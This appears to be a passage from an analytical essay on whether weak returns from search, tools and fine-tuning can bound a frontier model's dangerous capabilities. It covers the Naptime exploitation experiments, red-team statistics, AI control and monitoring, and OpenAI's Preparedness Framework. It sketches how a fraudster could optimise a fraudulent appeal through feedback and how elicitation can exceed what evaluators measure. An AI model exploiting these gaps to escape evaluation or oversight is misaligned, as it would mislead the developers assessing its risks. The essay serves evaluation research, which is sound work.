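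Naptime gave the same model a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger, and allowed it up to 16 steps per attempt. These are GPT-4 Turbo's scores when the best of several attempts counts, including a rerun of the original prompt:

| Method | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the original prompt, every solution was partial and earned half a point, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.50 with more attempts. An evaluator who had studied only repeated sampling could have predicted that limit correctly, but a single attempt with the tools would have exceeded it.

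A small change in wording also mattered. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with 20 Naptime attempts, and up to 0.72 after the researchers added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained little from the tools, scoring 0.21 with them and 0.19 without. On a second set of tasks, which involved crashing a program, GPT-4 Turbo's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.42 to 0.76. When the researchers removed an easy crash that the benchmark had included by accident, the rise was from 0.32 to 0.55.

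Naptime shows that weak returns from one method are poor evidence about another, but not that a scaffold could improve persuasion or strategic planning as much. Naptime relied on what its designers call perfect verification, since a program can check automatically whether an exploit worked.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations can help with misuse, where evaluators only have to get more out of a model than attackers can. If nobody steals the model's weights, evaluators may have an advantage, such as access to a version without safety training. The standard is higher for an AI system that might cause harm on its own, because it could use abilities that no evaluator has brought out.

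### Testing the premises

A developer who wanted to turn weak returns into an upper bound would need four premises:

1. Measured returns to search are small.
2. No much better scorer will appear while the system is in use.
3. Other methods, such as fusion, tools and fine-tuning, will add no more than a stated margin.
4. The harmful level of capability lies above the present level plus that margin.

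Measured returns are small for averaging short-range forecasts and for choosing among frontier models' persuasive replies, but not for choosing among edits of a draft. Nobody has measured the returns for choosing among strategic plans.

Some broader evidence suggests a limit on search. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) plots benchmark scores against tokens used and finds that the gains levelled off in every half-year period. On a science benchmark, models trained with about a tenth as much compute had to use roughly 14 times as many tokens to reach the same score. If this pattern holds, a model's training limits how much search can add.

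However, most of these benchmarks have checkable answers, and the curves compare different models at different budgets instead of one model at several budgets. The number of tokens at which scores peaked also generally grew over time, so next year's models may keep improving past the point where this year's plateau.

The premise that nobody will build a much better scorer is hard to defend outside forecasting. The predictor of research outcomes and the reward model for prose were each trained on fewer than 10,000 examples, a number that a small team could collect.

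A small gain from selection may leave a lot of room for a better scorer. In one persuasion experiment, frontier models gained 0.80 points from using a reward model to select replies. By the selection formula, a perfect scorer would have gained 1.6 points if the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true persuasiveness, or 4 points if the correlation was 0.2. Nobody has measured the correlation, so a developer can't infer from the small gain how much a better scorer would add.

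The premise about other methods looks even weaker. In the Thomson experiments, fusion beat selection. Prompting a model to use facts increased persuasion more than reply selection did for frontier models. Trained writers preferred human passages to a model's at first, but preferred the model's after it was fine-tuned.

A developer must define the harmful level that the premise refers to. The cyber template uses human skill levels. If a developer did the same for persuasion, the argument would fail, because frontier models already persuade better than elite debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations.

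A model managing a simulated lending company would have a wider margin, since the best model reached only about half the finance professionals' valuation. But a gain as large as the biggest one from adding memory in other simulated businesses would bring it to more than 90% of their valuation. The simulations differ, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that a score of half the threshold may not leave a safe margin.

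### A small gain at a high level

A bound on the gain from search does not limit a model's overall capability. The models that gained little from reply selection were already highly persuasive. A new model changes both the capability level and the gain. Moving from an older GPT-4o to a newer one added several times as much persuasiveness as reply selection did for frontier models. A new model may also write more varied replies or judge them better, in which case the old estimate of the gain no longer applies.

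In cybersecurity, a claim about the capability level itself soon became outdated. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), its policy for testing and managing severe risks, stated that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as cybersecurity. Less than 17 months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the framework's Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

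### Attackers with a live audience

An attacker may also have a scorer that the evaluator lacks. Researchers pay people to join persuasion experiments, while a fraudster with a large mailing list can count clicks or donations at almost no extra cost. The evaluator would then not meet Barnett and Thiergart's condition that evaluators get more out of the model than an attacker can.

Suppose 2% of people who receive a fraudulent charity appeal give money, and the true rates for sixteen versions of the appeal have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. If the attacker sends each version to n people, the observed rate has a sampling error of about 14/√n percentage points. With 4,900 people per version, the error is also 0.2 points, so the correlation ρ between observed and true rates is 0.71. Choosing the version that brought in the most donations would raise the expected rate to about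 2.25%, or an eighth more donations.

The usual reply is that such feedback is slow, costly and visible. The example partly supports this. The test needs 78,400 recipients, some of whom will report the messages, and the attacker has to wait for donations to arrive, which is impossible during a conversation. An attacker who wants to persuade one particular official also has no large group to test messages on.

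But the attacker may only have to collect records of past conversations and their outcomes once, because these can train a reward model that scores new replies almost immediately, as in the persuasion experiments. Frontier models gained little in those experiments, which suggests a limit to the threat, though a more varied pool of replies might have produced a larger gain. Clicks would be a worse signal, because a sensational subject line can attract them without changing anyone's mind.

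Visibility helps only if someone is watching and can intervene. A developer can monitor a model that runs on its own servers, but not every copy of a model whose weights it has released. Goemans and colleagues point out that nobody can effectively take such a model offline. A developer that relies on monitoring is also making a different type of argument, a control argument, and needs separate evidence that its safeguards will stop attackers in time.

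Outcome feedback matters less in long-range forecasting, because an attacker has to wait for the outcome like everyone else. In strategic planning, it is more useful to someone who runs a thousand small scams and can compare strategies than to someone who runs a single company and gets one result. In AI research, developers may have the best feedback, since they can test many ideas on their own computers.

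### What evaluators can bound

Evaluators can bound the gain from averaging by measuring the variance between runs, as with GPT-5.1's forecasts.

Evaluators can bound the gain from selection by measuring headroom, which is how much better the best answer in the pool is than the average one. No scorer can pick an answer better than the best in the pool, so the bound holds even for a scorer that only the attacker has. A safety case should therefore rely on headroom, as measured by expert raters, and not on the gain from the evaluator's own scorer. It must also allow for a larger pool than the one tested. If answer quality follows a bell curve, the best of a million answers is about 2.75 times as far above average as the best of sixteen. If a few answers are far better than the rest, the increase could be much larger.

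A simpler bound applies when a harmful task either succeeds or fails. If one sample succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N samples succeeds is at most Np, and no rule for selecting among the samples can exceed that bound. With p at one in a million and 1,000 samples, the attacker's chance of success is at most 0.1%.

These bounds all assume that the model, prompt and tools stay fixed, which is why they don't cover the other methods:

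- Fusion can produce an answer better than any in the pool.
- Tools change what the model produces, as in the Naptime experiment.
- Fine-tuning changes the model, so measurements of the old model's variance and headroom no longer apply.

Evaluators can test these methods too, but their results are only lower bounds on what a better version might add.

### How little a null result can prove

Suppose evaluators make n independent attempts to get a harmful result and all of them fail. If the true success rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper 95% confidence limit on p of about 3/n. With 520 failed attempts, the limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

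That limit can still leave a lot of risk if an attacker tries many times. At a success rate of 0.57%, someone who makes 100 independent attempts and can recognise a success has about a 44% chance of getting one. To keep the chance below 5% for an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts, the evaluators would need nearly 60,000 failures in a row.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same mathematics to define an evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which one test result can change the odds that a model is dangerous, given a fixed testing budget. This ceiling limits the strength of the evidence, not the model's capability.

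For example, imagine that a dangerous model produces a harmful output for one prompt in 1,000, and an acceptable model for one in 2,000. After 520 prompts with no harmful output, the odds that the model is dangerous should be multiplied by

(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

An evaluator who began with even odds would lower the probability of danger only from 50% to about 44%. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same clean result would lower it to about 7%. Clean results can therefore be strong evidence against common harms, but rare ones need far more trials. These are Kaur's figures when the acceptable model has half the dangerous model's rate:

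| Dangerous model's harm rate | Clean trials to halve the odds | Clean trials to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

The trials must also be independent. A tester who writes a hundred prompts, each in response to the last answer, has run only one trial. Likewise, a search that generates sixteen drafts and revises the best one three times is one trial, no matter how many tokens it uses.

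One good search can provide as much evidence as thousands of simple prompts. If a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. But if a search with a weak scorer would find a dangerous ability only 20% of the time, and would never report one that is absent, a failure multiplies the odds by just 0.8. Repeating the search with the same scorer may add little evidence, because the scorer is likely to miss the same things again.

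To find out which case applies, evaluators need a positive control, meaning a model known to have the ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability. In domains without a verifier, evaluators could plant known successes instead. For example, they could mix research ideas that worked in unpublished experiments into a pool of ordinary ones and count how often the search picks them. If it usually misses them, weak returns on the real task provide very little support for an upper bound.

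The mathematics, which Kaur acknowledges is elementary, applies to results that either succeed or fail. For a graded outcome such as persuasion, evaluators would use the upper end of a confidence interval instead. A clean result is also weak evidence about methods the evaluators didn't try. Kaur finds that even a clean benchmark of any size does little to support the broader claim that no method could produce the harmful output, because it leaves the odds of a rare ability almost unchanged.

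### A dated claim with a margin

A defensible claim names the model, the methods and the date. To use invented numbers, a developer might state that, as of October 2026, its model moves attitudes by 10 points, that a perfect choice among 1,000 replies would add at most 3, and that fusion, tools and fine-tuning added at most 2 in tests. If the developer had set the harmful level at 25 points, a margin of 10 would remain for untried methods. Researchers haven't yet measured most of these quantities for any real model.

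The margin for untried methods is the hardest part to justify. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds because attackers may keep their improvements secret, and a government might have private data on software flaws that evaluators can't use for fine-tuning. They don't say how large the margin should be. Naptime shows that even a large margin can be too small. GPT-4 Turbo originally scored 0.05, so a tenfold margin would have put the bound at 0.50, but a single attempt with tools scored 0.71.

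The claim should also list events that require a new test:

- The developer releases a new model or updates the old one.
- A new scorer picks clearly better answers from the same pool.
- Someone publishes a scaffold that beats the evaluators' own.
- The developer allows fine-tuning or releases the weights.
- Search becomes much cheaper.

Cost limits how many samples an attacker can generate. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of AI capability falls by a factor of 73 in a typical year. The estimate is based on the cheapest model at each date, so the cost of running any one model probably falls more slowly.

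Retesting also requires someone to act on the result. The cyber template includes monitoring for new kinds of attack, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. A developer can't take a model offline once its weights are released, so the original margin has to cover improvements for as long as people use copies of it.

### What safety frameworks require

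Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* treats elicitation similarly. OpenAI says its tests should approximate what an attacker could get out of the model. The tests use the most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds, with fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI regards any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" and says it reassesses its tests as techniques change. But its elicitation rules set no numerical margin and no expiry date for results.

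The framework is less cautious about fine-tuning by OpenAI itself. If a model is below the High threshold, the company's fine-tuned versions of it ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to think their capability has risen significantly. This is close to the premise that other methods add little capability. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models.

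Other developers have used margins more explicitly. Barnett and Thiergart write that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both discussed a safety buffer, a gap between the abilities that serve as a warning and the dangerous ones. They consider the assumption that the warning abilities will appear first poorly supported, because both could appear at the same time.

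OpenAI tracks three areas, including research ability, which it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research. A model could be an excellent engineer and still choose research questions badly, as the agents in the six-day experiments did. Weak returns on judging ideas therefore can't show that a model is below the High threshold.

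According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework after recent models had reached "medium" risk. OpenAI argues that persuasion doesn't fit the framework's criteria, which focus on severe harm such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It instead handles persuasion through usage rules and misuse investigations. The framework therefore has no threshold for an inability argument about persuasion to use. It doesn't track creative writing, forecasting or strategic planning either.

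These rules may soon change. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework because its models are approaching or crossing the existing thresholds. The company's response includes stronger monitoring, which requires about 20% more computation according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring, all of which would support a control argument instead of an inability argument.
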